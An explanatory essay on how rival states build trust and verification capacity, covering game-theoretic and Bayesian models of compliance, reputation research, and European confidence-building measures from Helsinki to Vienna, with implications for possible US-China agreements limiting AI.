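# How long rival states need to build trust and verification capacity, and whether AI can shorten it

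## Trust, verification and the sources of delay

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons or military activities. No court or police force can make them comply, so each state has to find out for itself whether the other is keeping the agreement. The United States signed eight nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union and then Russia between 1972 and 2010, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). Over that period, the means of checking expanded from satellites and other remote sensors to include inspections inside missile bases. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the last of those treaties has expired with nothing to replace it. Researchers have begun to ask whether similar agreements could limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and how quickly rivals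 could learn to check them.

Past efforts to build verification capacity have moved at very different speeds. On 28 May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that American seismologists had a station near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan six weeks later. By contrast, the Group of Scientific Experts, the international body that designed the seismic network for monitoring a global test ban, worked for twenty years.

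The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets six weeks of installing portable instruments in one region against twenty years of designing a worldwide system that dozens of governments could accept. Scale explains only part of the difference, though. For much of those twenty years, governments were not negotiating the ban that the network was meant to verify.

### Trust, confidence and capacity

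Trust, confidence in present compliance and verification capacity are different things, and in practice a state can have one without the others. The common claim that rivals must trust each other before they can disarm conflates them. Trust here means one state's belief that another will keep a commitment even when it would gain by breaking it, so it concerns intentions and future behavior. Confidence in present compliance is the belief that the rival is under the limit today. Verification capacity consists of the instruments, trained people, access rights, baseline data and procedures that a state needs to verify an agreement. The baseline is the first verified inventory, against which inspectors measure later changes.

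Suppose two neighbours, A and B, agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each. A has trust without confidence if its leaders, after years of dealing with B's, believe they mean to honour the limit but know that B's army keeps poor records and may have miscounted. If A also has no satellites and no right to visit, it lacks capacity too. Now suppose B's missile depot burned down last week in front of the world's press. A can be confident that B is under the limit today, even if A expects B to cheat as soon as it rebuilds and has no way to watch it. In a third case, A has satellites, inspectors and a treaty right of entry, but it suspects the worst and the first inspection is a month away, so it has capacity without trust or confidence.

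Scholars disagree about what trust is. Andrew Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* defines it, in the wording quoted by Wheeler (2008), as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, thinks this definition is too thin, because a state that cooperates only when it suits it gives up nothing, and trust is needed where the partner must pass up a gain. For a government deciding whether to disarm, the two accounts predict different conduct only when a new leader or a new weapon changes what the rival wants.

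Confidence can also be misplaced. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that a state facing a possible enemy should want to be as confident as the facts justify, but no more. Verification capacity is valuable because it supplies those facts.

### Why restraint is hard to agree on

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the table below, states A and B each choose between restraint and arming. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and the dilemma depends only on their order.

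| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to arm. If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases, and so does B, so both arm and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, concluded from this model that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does a state little harm, when it gains little by exploiting others, when mutual restraint is worth a lot and an arms race is expensive, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

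Verification deters cheating by lowering its expected payoff. Detection helps only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond, which depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, and the breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn the violation into a decisive advantage. Let *p* be the probability that A discovers B's cheating soon enough to respond. If A does, both arm and B gets 1; otherwise B gets 5. B's expected payoff from cheating is therefore 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, which falls below the 3 that B gets from compliance once *p* passes one half.

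The same arithmetic shows how far verification can replace trust. Suppose A intends to comply, and let *t* be its estimate of the chance that B would comply even if unmonitored. Without monitoring, restraint is worth 3*t* to A and an open arms race is worth 1, so A should sign only if *t* is above one third. With a 40% chance of timely detection, that threshold falls to about 23%. Once the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds one half, a self-interested B has no reason to cheat, and A can sign without trusting B at all, provided that A has judged B's payoffs correctly.

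The result depends heavily on that proviso. Suppose one number changes, so that B expects to win an open race and values it at 4. B then gets at least 4 by cheating, even if A is certain to catch it, and only 3 by complying, so no improvement in *p* will help. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that verifying limits on AI cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, and that a state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, however well it works.

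Rival states deal with each other repeatedly, and Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games showed that self-interested players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by answering each defection in kind. The stability of that strategy depends on prompt retaliation, as Lipson observes, and a state cannot retaliate promptly against a defection it has not detected.

### Monitoring and verification

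Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification means using that information, together with other evidence, to judge whether the state is complying with an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides the available methods into unilateral ones, which need no help from the state being checked, and cooperative ones, in which that state tries to show that it is complying.

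The main unilateral method is national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. The two US-Soviet agreements of 1972, one on missile defences and one on missile launchers, relied solely on these, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. Neither side pressed for an exact definition of the term. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, American officials feared that an incomplete list of systems would leave the more secret ones unprotected by the treaty, and they did not want to discuss those systems with Moscow.

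On-site inspection is the most familiar cooperative method. Inspectors from another party or an international body visit a facility that the agreement covers. Some visits are routine, and others are challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and gave each side access to the other's missile bases.

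None of this yields certainty, and negotiators did not ask for it. The usual standard, as the Arms Control Association puts it, is that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation before it endangers the state's security. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the US Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty offered high but not perfect confidence. The US-Soviet treaties set up no independent body to rule on compliance, so each government analysed the data and reached its own verdict. Podvig and Woolf stress that such verdicts are almost always matters of judgement and sometimes rest more on politics than on technical evidence.

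### Where the time goes

Seven kinds of work or waiting account for most of the delay in building such arrangements.

- Learning about a rival. Beliefs about intentions change with conduct, and conduct tells an observer most when the rival had a real opportunity to cheat. Such opportunities do not come on demand.
- Inventing instruments. In 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake.
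- Agreeing on instruments. A working device is not yet an acceptable one. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions with equipment placed within a few hundred metres of the bomb, while most specialists preferred distant seismometers, according to Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the 1986 project.
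- Fielding inspectors. States must recruit and train them, and must also settle where they may go and what they may measure. The inspection protocol of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) ran to 74 pages.
- Establishing completeness, the property of a declaration that leaves nothing relevant out. Inspectors can count the missiles in a declared depot. Showing that no undeclared depot exists is a much larger task.
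- Protecting secrets. Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that an adversary could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Both sides need time to design procedures that reveal the one without the other, and may fail.
- Waiting for political willingness. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts see the INF Treaty and START as results of a change in US-Soviet relations that had already happened. Willingness can also remove delay: the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party endorsed the seismic project in *On building seismic stations* (1986), a resolution dated 9 July, the day the first station went up.

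Progress on some of these delays lasts longer than progress on others. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* argues that a technical problem, once solved, stays solved, whereas détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. This seems right about instruments but too optimistic about the people who use them. Mayhew and colleagues warn that the skills of future negotiators may wither while negotiations stall. Similarly, a state that loses its experienced inspectors loses part of its verification capacity, even if every sensor still works.

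### Elapsed time and time needed

The time that verification requires is how long the work would take if the parties wanted it done and paid for it. This is different from elapsed time, the time between a first proposal and a treaty. The time required cannot be shorter than serial time, the total time taken by steps that must be done one after another.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Negotiators drafted it in about three weeks, according to a participant's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), but the United States took 16 years to ratify it. Amramina and Pilipenko blame American governments that wanted to keep testing and used doubts about monitoring as a pretext. Their account is sympathetic to the Soviet side, and the doubts had some basis. Seismic waves appear to lose less energy in the rock under the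 Kazakh site than under the Nevada site, so a Soviet explosion could look larger than an American one of equal yield, and seismologists disagreed about how to correct for this. Some of the delay therefore came from a scientific dispute and some from political reluctance, but the dates alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

The earlier attempt at a complete test ban is a clearer case of deadlock. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest. The formal negotiations that produced a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994, according to Acronym's *Comprehensive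 Test Ban Treaty* (1996), and finished in 1996.

Neither "more than thirty years" nor "less than three" accurately describes how long the ban took. The longer figure includes long periods when nobody was negotiating, and the shorter one leaves out the preparatory work of the Group of Scientific Experts, without which the negotiators would have had no tested seismic system to write into the treaty.

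The distinction matters for AI because its capabilities change within months, and a monitoring system that took twenty years to build would arrive far too late. An agreement between the United States and China would limit AI, but AI might also help monitor that agreement, so it might shorten some delays and add to others. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could within a few years of serious effort. Their estimate covers how long the work would take and leaves open when, or whether, it will begin.

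## How a record of compliance changes a rival's beliefs

A state that has kept an agreement for ten years has given its rival some evidence that it will comply in the eleventh. The strength of that evidence depends on what a state that meant to cheat would have done in that time. Ten clean years are strong evidence if such a state would probably have cheated by now and the rival would probably have noticed, but almost no evidence if it would have complied anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, expresses this reasoning as a calculation.

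### Learning from clean periods

Suppose state A is watching state B, which is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. B never cheats if it is trustworthy, but if it is untrustworthy, it cheats in each period with probability *q*, and A detects the cheating with probability *d*. A never raises a false alarm, B never changes type, and what happens in one period has no effect on the next.

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds that B is trustworthy are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not, so a belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, A multiplies these odds by a ratio: the chance of seeing what it saw if B is trustworthy, divided by the chance of seeing the same thing if B is untrustworthy. A trustworthy B produces a clean period every time, so the top of the ratio is 1. An untrustworthy B spoils a period only if it cheats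 and A catches it, which happens with probability *qd*, so the bottom is 1 − *qd*. Each clean period therefore multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *qd*), and *n* of them do so *n* times over:

odds after *n* clean periods = prior odds × (1/(1 − *qd*))ⁿ

A single detected violation, on the same assumptions, reduces trust to zero, because only an untrustworthy state can produce one.

If A starts out 20% confident that B is trustworthy and wants to reach 90%, the odds must rise 36-fold, from 0.25 to 9. The table gives the number of clean periods this takes for some illustrative values of *q* and *d*.

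| Chance that an untrustworthy B cheats (*q*) | Chance that A detects it (*d*) | Odds multiply each clean period by | Clean periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.43 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1.18 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 178 |

The number of clean periods A needs depends more on how confident it must become than on how confident it is at the start. With *q* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, A needs 32 clean periods if it starts at 5% and 14 if it starts at 50%. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to arm, A could sign an unmonitored agreement once it thought B more than one-third likely to comply. Starting from 20%, A would pass that threshold after five clean periods.

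### What better monitoring cannot supply

Perfect detection roughly halves the wait in the first two rows of the table. Better detection cannot shorten it further, because *d* cannot exceed 1 and a clean period can therefore multiply the odds by at most 1/(1 − *q*). If an untrustworthy rival would rarely have cheated anyway, as in the last row, A must still wait 178 periods even with perfect monitoring, because monitoring shows A more of what B does without making B face temptations.

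Checking more often does not solve this problem. Suppose that *q* is a yearly chance of 30%. One clean year under perfect monitoring multiplies the odds by 1.43. If A checks every month instead, the same 30% is spread over twelve months at a little under 3% each, and twelve clean months together still multiply the odds by 1.43. An analyst who used 0.3 as the chance for each month would multiply the odds by 72 over the year and be badly overconfident. Monthly checks do help if A was missing violations, because a violation that lasts all year gives A twelve chances to notice it, which pushes *d* towards 1. In the example, this reduces the 23 years towards 11, but even daily checks would not reduce them below 11.

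The value of *q* also depends on *d*, because good monitoring deters cheating. With the payoffs used earlier, a self-interested B has no reason to cheat once A's chance of timely detection passes one half. While the monitoring lasts, that B behaves as a trustworthy state would, so its *q* is zero and each clean period leaves A's odds unchanged. The third row of the table shows a milder case, in which detection doubles from 0.5 to 1 but B cheats half as often, so A still needs 23 periods. With better monitoring, A has good reason to be more confident that B is complying today, but A learns nothing extra about what B would do if the inspectors left.

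So the verification that makes an agreement safe can also slow the growth of trust. This is a serious problem for a government that hopes to start with intrusive checks and relax them after a record of compliance, but not necessarily for one that intends to keep its inspectors in place permanently.

### Rivals who wait

Assuming that an untrustworthy B cheats at random, with the same chance every year, is a simplification, because a government that planned to cheat would choose when to do it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models an agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The second agent benefits from building a reputation for reliability and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend, since good behaviour brings larger opportunities later (Salonen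 and Wiberg 1987, *Reputation Pays*).

In an example from Salonen and Wiberg, the board of a trade union club must choose someone for a post in each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per term. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and nothing if he follows his own, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms it can do better with the abler one, even if he is secretly an opponent. An opponent in the post gets 3 from a term in which he follows his own policy and 2 from a term in which he follows the board's. But once he reveals himself by following his own policy, he risks losing the post, and out of it he gets at most 1 per term. His best plan is to follow the board's policy for three terms, choose at random in the fourth, and follow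 his own in the fifth.

After three faithful terms, the board still puts the probability that the candidate shares its aims at one third, because sympathisers and opponents behave identically in those terms. The fourth term is the only one in which an opponent is tempted to be unfaithful. Every sympathiser stays faithful in that term but only half of the opponents do, so if the candidate is faithful again, the probability rises to one half.

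The mathematics comes from Kreps and Wilson (1982). *Reputation and Imperfect Information* studies a monopolist facing a series of possible competitors in separate markets. Each competitor enters or stays out, and the monopolist either accepts an entry or fights it at a loss. The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that if everyone knows the monopolist's payoffs, it cannot build a reputation for fighting. In the last market, the monopolist has no later competitors to deter, so it accepts entry. The second-to-last competitor foresees this and enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor.

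Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. A monopolist that does not enjoy fighting then has a reason to pretend that it does, and it keeps pretending until near the end. Even a very slight suspicion can sustain the pretence. Suppose that a competitor gains 0.5 from an unopposed entry and loses 0.5 in a fight. With *n* markets still to play, it stays out if it thinks the chance of facing a real fighter is above 0.5ⁿ. For ten markets that is 1 in 1,024, so a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 is enough. Seeing the monopolist fight does not strengthen the suspicion as long as a real fighter and a pretender would both be certain to fight.

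The same reasoning applies to arms control, with compliance in place of fighting. A state that would like to cheat complies for as long as its partner's future restraint is worth more to it than a violation now. Its partner can therefore watch it comply for twenty years and know no more about its character than on the day of signing. The partner still benefits from that compliance. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board in their model is better off not knowing the truth, because an able opponent who behaves well serves it better than the safe candidate would. An agreement with a state that is only pretending to be trustworthy likewise limits weapons for as long as the pretence benefits that state, and the danger is that its partner won't foresee when the benefit will end.

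Intelligence services have used the method. According to the CIA's *Observations on Double Agent*, Soviet services were willing to give away valuable true information through an important double agent so that the other side would accept him as genuine. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treated double agents, broken codes and new weapons as one problem. Using a means of surprise usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. If the owner is saving it, its good conduct when the stakes are low is a poor guide to how it will act when they are high.

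Waiting is also risky. In a paper extending the model to cyber weapons, Axelrod (2014) notes that a state that holds a double agent back too long for an important event may find that the target has discovered him and made him useless. Monitoring that might uncover a hidden programme would likewise put pressure on a cheating state to use the programme early or give it up. But better monitoring may not always help, because the 1979 model also implied that improvements in observation may increase the potential for surprise and deception. For example, a state could learn which signs its rival relies on and deliberately produce them.

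*Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy in which a sender times its deception by how much the receiver trusts it. The sender reports truthfully while its credibility is low, starts to deceive when its credibility reaches an upper threshold, and returns to telling the truth when its credibility drops below a lower threshold. If a rival followed such a policy, the rise in A's trust from 20% to 90% would bring a violation closer.

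These models are relevant to a hopeful argument about AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification of an agreement to hold back artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be far from perfect. On this view, racing is so dangerous that a state would break the agreement only if it believed another state was doing so. Verification might then be needed mainly to establish some initial trust, which would grow as states complied.

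If the premise is right, A can manage with much less than 90% confidence, and a short record may be enough. The self-reinforcement is harder to accept. The state to worry about is one that rejects the premise and thinks it can win the race safely. Such a state might see no reason to break the treaty until a decisive system was within reach. Its *q* would be close to zero in the early years, so its rival would learn very little from its compliance then. Faster learning would require costly signals (acts that a would-be cheater would be unwilling to imitate) or stakes that rise step by step.

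### False alarms and ambiguous events

Real monitoring systems raise false alarms. Suppose that A's sensors do so in 5% of periods, whatever B is doing, with *q* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5 as before. A clean period still raises the odds that B is trustworthy by the same factor, because false alarms interrupt otherwise clean periods equally often for both types of state. But a trustworthy B now has about a 69% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 23 periods. An alarm comes up 5% of the time if B is trustworthy and about 19% of the time if it is not, so each one divides the odds by nearly four and cancels about eight clean periods. At the average rate of progress, a trustworthy B needs about 41 periods to bring A's confidence to 90%, or about 59 if the false alarm rate is 10%.

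How much an alarm should lower an observer's trust also depends on how often the observer thinks innocent states set one off, and observers disagree about that rate. An analyst who puts it at 1% will divide the odds that the state is complying by about 16 after a single alarm, while a colleague who puts it at 20% will divide them by 1.6. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same event. Seismologists likewise drew different conclusions from the same evidence because they disagreed over how to correct for the rock under the Kazakh test site.

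The detection probability *d* can be just as uncertain. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models an inspection between two fictitious states, using a design from the arms control verification group at AWE, the British nuclear weapons establishment. The host supplies a pool of instruments for judging whether an object is a weapon. The inspectors choose one or two to measure the object and can examine others for tampering, but they cannot use the same instrument for both. The examination may also miss tampering. A clean result therefore depends on the object, the instrument and the check on the instrument, and an inspector who is unsure about any of them should give that result less weight.

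A state also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, analysed a seller whose good products sometimes break. No seller would survive if buyers left for ever after one breakdown, but sellers would have no reason to make good products if buyers never left. The arrangement that works in the model is for buyers to stop paying for a limited time after a breakdown and then come back. Even honest sellers go through such spells, and Cabral suggests that trust may not be possible without occasionally losing it. A treaty partner that temporarily suspends its own obligations after an unexplained event is doing something similar, and the state it does this to will sometimes be innocent.

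Noise hurts honest states, but it also helps dishonest ones avoid detection. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to financial insiders whose private information is imperfect. When an insider's announcement turns out wrong, the public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. A state has the same protection if its cheating resembles accidents or poor record-keeping. Its rival's trust falls, but may never fall far enough for the rival to conclude that the state is cheating.

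### Whether states judge by the record

Some political scientists doubt that governments learn from each other's conduct, which everything so far has assumed. Their evidence is about resolve, a state's willingness to risk war for its aims, rather than compliance with treaties, but both raise the question of whether leaders predict a rival's behaviour from what it did before.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, examined German decisions during the crises of the 1930s in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, rather than believing them less after each retreat. *Calculating Credibility* used declassified documents to extend the test to the Berlin crises of the 1950s and 1960s and the Cuban missile crisis, and again concluded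 that leaders judge credibility by power and interests in the present crisis. Press also found that leaders were inconsistent, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*. They ignored whether an enemy had kept its commitments but took care to keep their own, because they assumed the enemy was keeping track.

Jonathan Mercer reached a related conclusion in 1996 from three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. He tested whether deterrence theory or social psychology better explained how reputations form. He argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character, so an adversary can become known as resolute but not as weak. If leaders reason the same way about arms control, they would attribute a rival's compliance to its weak economy or fear of getting caught,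 but a violation to its character. Even with excellent monitoring, years of compliance would then build little trust, while a violation would do lasting damage.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) give the most direct reply in *Revisiting Reputation*. They argue that Press should not contrast a state's past conduct with its interests, because that conduct is one of the main sources of its rivals' beliefs about those interests. Once leaders have formed such a belief, they don't need to mention the incidents behind it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also think the critics should have looked for the effect of past conduct earlier, in the decision to start a dispute, because leaders in the middle of a crisis talk about new information.

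Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister inferred from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain settled colonial disputes by making deals rather than fighting. A historian who read only the records from after the landing would find the Argentines insisting that Britain cared little for the islands, but no mention of where they got the idea. The case supports the claim that past conduct shapes beliefs, but it also shows that those beliefs can be wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and took the islands back.

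Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then tested the argument on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without using force, and asked whether other states were more likely to challenge it afterwards. A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. This estimate allows for military capabilities, alliances, distance, type of government and how often the state usually got into disputes. The effect was weaker among states that had taken no part in the original dispute, whose likelihood of issuing a challenge rose by about 60%. A change of leader did not erase a state's bad reputation.

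This is better evidence than a handful of crises, but it is still a correlation. Some weakness that the control variables miss may lead a state both to yield and to attract later challenges. It is also evidence about threats, and keeping a promise is a different kind of conduct. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research on promises showing that states that honour their alliances are sought after as partners and get better terms. A sceptic they were answering conceded, also in War on the Rocks, that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but still rejected the cruder idea that a country must intervene in one place to be believed in another. A later review article, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes recent books as moving towards agreement that reputation matters and turning to when it matters most.

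On balance, the evidence suggests that states learn from a rival's conduct but forget more than the formula allows. In the formula, a clean year from two decades ago counts as much as a recent one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo instead assumed in their main tests that an incident loses a tenth of its effect each year and has none after a decade, reasoning that the causes of a state's behaviour shift over time. If clean years faded at that rate, an unbroken record could never count for more than five and a half clean years at full weight. With *q* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, A's confidence would start at 20% and level off at about 38%, however long B complied. Perfect detection would raise the ceiling to about 64%. The rate of fading comes from a study of resolve and may be wrong for treaties, but any steady fading would cap A's confidence.

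A state's record on one issue also carries over poorly to others. A state that had backed down over territory in the previous year was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so for ten years. Backing down over other issues had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. If compliance works the same way, the United States and China could still have to learn most of what they need to know about whether the other will keep an AI agreement, even if both had kept every nuclear or trade agreement they ever signed.

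## Confidence-building measures from Helsinki to the US-China AI dialogue

The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI, so neither has a record of compliance for the other to study. Such rivals have often begun with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of military exercises and invitations to observe them, which reduce uncertainty without limiting weapons. European states negotiated these measures for fifteen years before they agreed to cut their armies. The two countries have tried them on and off since the 1990s, and in September 2026 they agreed to extend them to AI.

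### How advance notice works

If two neighbouring armies tell each other every autumn which large exercises they will hold in the coming year, each learns what a normal year looks like on the other side. Unlisted movements stand out, and officers can ask about them. With practice, they learn whom to call and what an ordinary answer sounds like. Darilek's history of the European measures, *East–West Confidence-Building*, suggests that the habit of sharing information by agreement may matter more than the details. Neighbours would have learned of most exercises from their own intelligence services anyway.

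Advance notice helps an observer tell routine troop movements from preparations for an attack. Suppose a peaceful neighbour moves a large force in 20% of months, and a neighbour preparing an attack is certain to do so. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a movement without any notice system in place multiplies the observer's odds of an attack by 5. Now suppose the two sides agree to announce large movements, and a peaceful army announces 90% of them. It then makes announced movements in 18% of months and unannounced ones in 2%. If the observer thinks an attacker is equally likely to announce a movement or not, an announced movement multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.8, but an unannounced one multiplies them by 25.

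The benefit disappears if attackers always announce their movements. An announced movement would then multiply the odds of an attack by 5.6, slightly more than before the agreement, and an observer who still used 2.8 would underestimate the risk. Critics of the early European measures raised this problem when they warned that a notified exercise, even with invited observers, could be the prelude to a surprise attack. Darilek accepts that the first set of measures did not resolve their objection.

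Advance notice builds less trust because a dishonest army can announce a routine exercise as easily as an honest one. A rival therefore learns little about intentions from years of proper notice.

### From Helsinki to Vienna

The first European confidence-building measures were part of the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in August 1975. Neither superpower was keen on them, but neutral and non-aligned countries insisted because they had no part in the talks on troop cuts that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were holding in Vienna. Under the Final Act, states were to give each other 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and could choose to invite observers. These commitments were political rather than legal, and nobody had a right to check whether states were keeping them.

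These rules gave little protection once relations worsened. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland's borders to intimidate Poles who wanted reform. Advance notice does not make an exercise less frightening to the country it targets. After these exercises and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, governments wanted stronger measures. They spent much of a three-year meeting in Madrid arguing over what a new conference should discuss, then negotiated in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986. Darilek puts the whole effort at more than six years.

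The table uses Darilek's figures to compare the Helsinki rules with those agreed at Stockholm and those in the Vienna Document of March 1992, which revised the 1990 original.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice period** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Size that requires notice** | 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks |
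| **Observers** | If the host chooses | Compulsory above 17,000 troops | Compulsory above 13,000 troops |
| **Checks on the ground** | None | Inspection on demand, up to three a year in any one country | The same, plus visits to check declared data |
| **Limits on large exercises** | None | One to two years' notice for the largest | One above 40,000 troops in any two years |

The biggest change at Stockholm was a right of inspection that the host could not refuse. A state with doubts about a military activity could demand to see it. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors had 48 hours to inspect by land or air, though the host could keep them away from especially sensitive points. American officers carried out the first inspection in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Inspections under the INF Treaty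 began in the United States and the Soviet Union the following year.

Under these rules, a state preparing an attack could either announce its preparations and risk inspectors finding something odd, or break the rules and lose the surprise. Refusing an inspection would also have warned other states.

Analysts disagreed about whether that was enough to stop a determined attacker. Some thought a government could keep to the calendar, sit through several inspections and still attack without warning, while others thought the risk of discovery was too great. If a country held 20 notifiable exercises a year and used one of them as cover, three inspections a year chosen at random would have a 15% chance of reaching that one. Inspectors would presumably do better by going where they were most suspicious. But the disagreement was largely about how much risk an attacker would accept, which can't be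 settled by counting inspections. Darilek worries that three inspections may have been too few even to clear up an honest misunderstanding, although a host could always volunteer for more.

A second weakness was the exemption for alerts, which are exercises called without warning to the troops taking part. A state had to report these only when they began, so it could still hold a huge exercise in the middle of a crisis, when an exercise is most useful for intimidation and most likely to make things worse. The Vienna negotiators left the exemption in place.

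They did make it easier to ask questions. The 1990 document set up a computer network between the capitals and a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, and it required states to consult about unusual military activities and exchange detailed data about their forces. Limits on what armies could do were harder to agree. In November 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and other major weapons. NATO had also proposed that states should give 42 days' notice before calling up 40,000 or more reservists, but negotiators left that rule out of the treaty. They did so partly because they faced the deadline of a summit that month, and partly because the Soviet threat was already fading and fewer people thought such rules worth the trouble.

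Technology accounts for almost none of the eleven years between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements. The inspectors at Minsk needed only maps and binoculars, which were already available, but permission to inspect was new. Earlier measures had also waited mainly for political agreement. Diplomats proposed forerunners of these ideas at a conference on surprise attack in 1958 and again at disarmament talks in 1962, but Washington and Moscow didn't set up their hotline until June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

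### Did small steps lead to arms reductions?

Modest measures may have prepared the way for large ones, and the order of events fits this reading. Talks on cutting forces in central Europe opened in 1973 and were still deadlocked in the 1980s, while the talks on confidence-building produced two agreements. Real cuts came after states had put both agreements into practice, and Darilek finds it hard to imagine that the cuts could have come first. The confidence-building talks also continued through the war in Afghanistan, the crackdown in Poland and the quarrel over new NATO missiles, when much other arms control had stalled. NATO's proposals for the CFE talks, which included data exchanges and inspections, drew heavily on existing practice.

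The rival explanation is that progress had to wait for political change, above all a new leader in Moscow. Progress came in bursts, after the Cuban crisis, during the détente of the early 1970s and under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspection at Stockholm in August 1986, about 17 months after Gorbachev took power and in the last weeks of the conference. Darilek also supplies much of the evidence for this view. He sees no clear and direct connection between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements and the CFE Treaty. He links the treaty's cuts to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and he thinks the two agreements had little to do with those revolutions.

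That last judgement may be too strong. Historians such as Daniel Thomas credit the human-rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act with helping dissidents in Eastern Europe organise. If they are right, the Final Act did contribute to the revolutions, but through those promises rather than the notices of manoeuvres.

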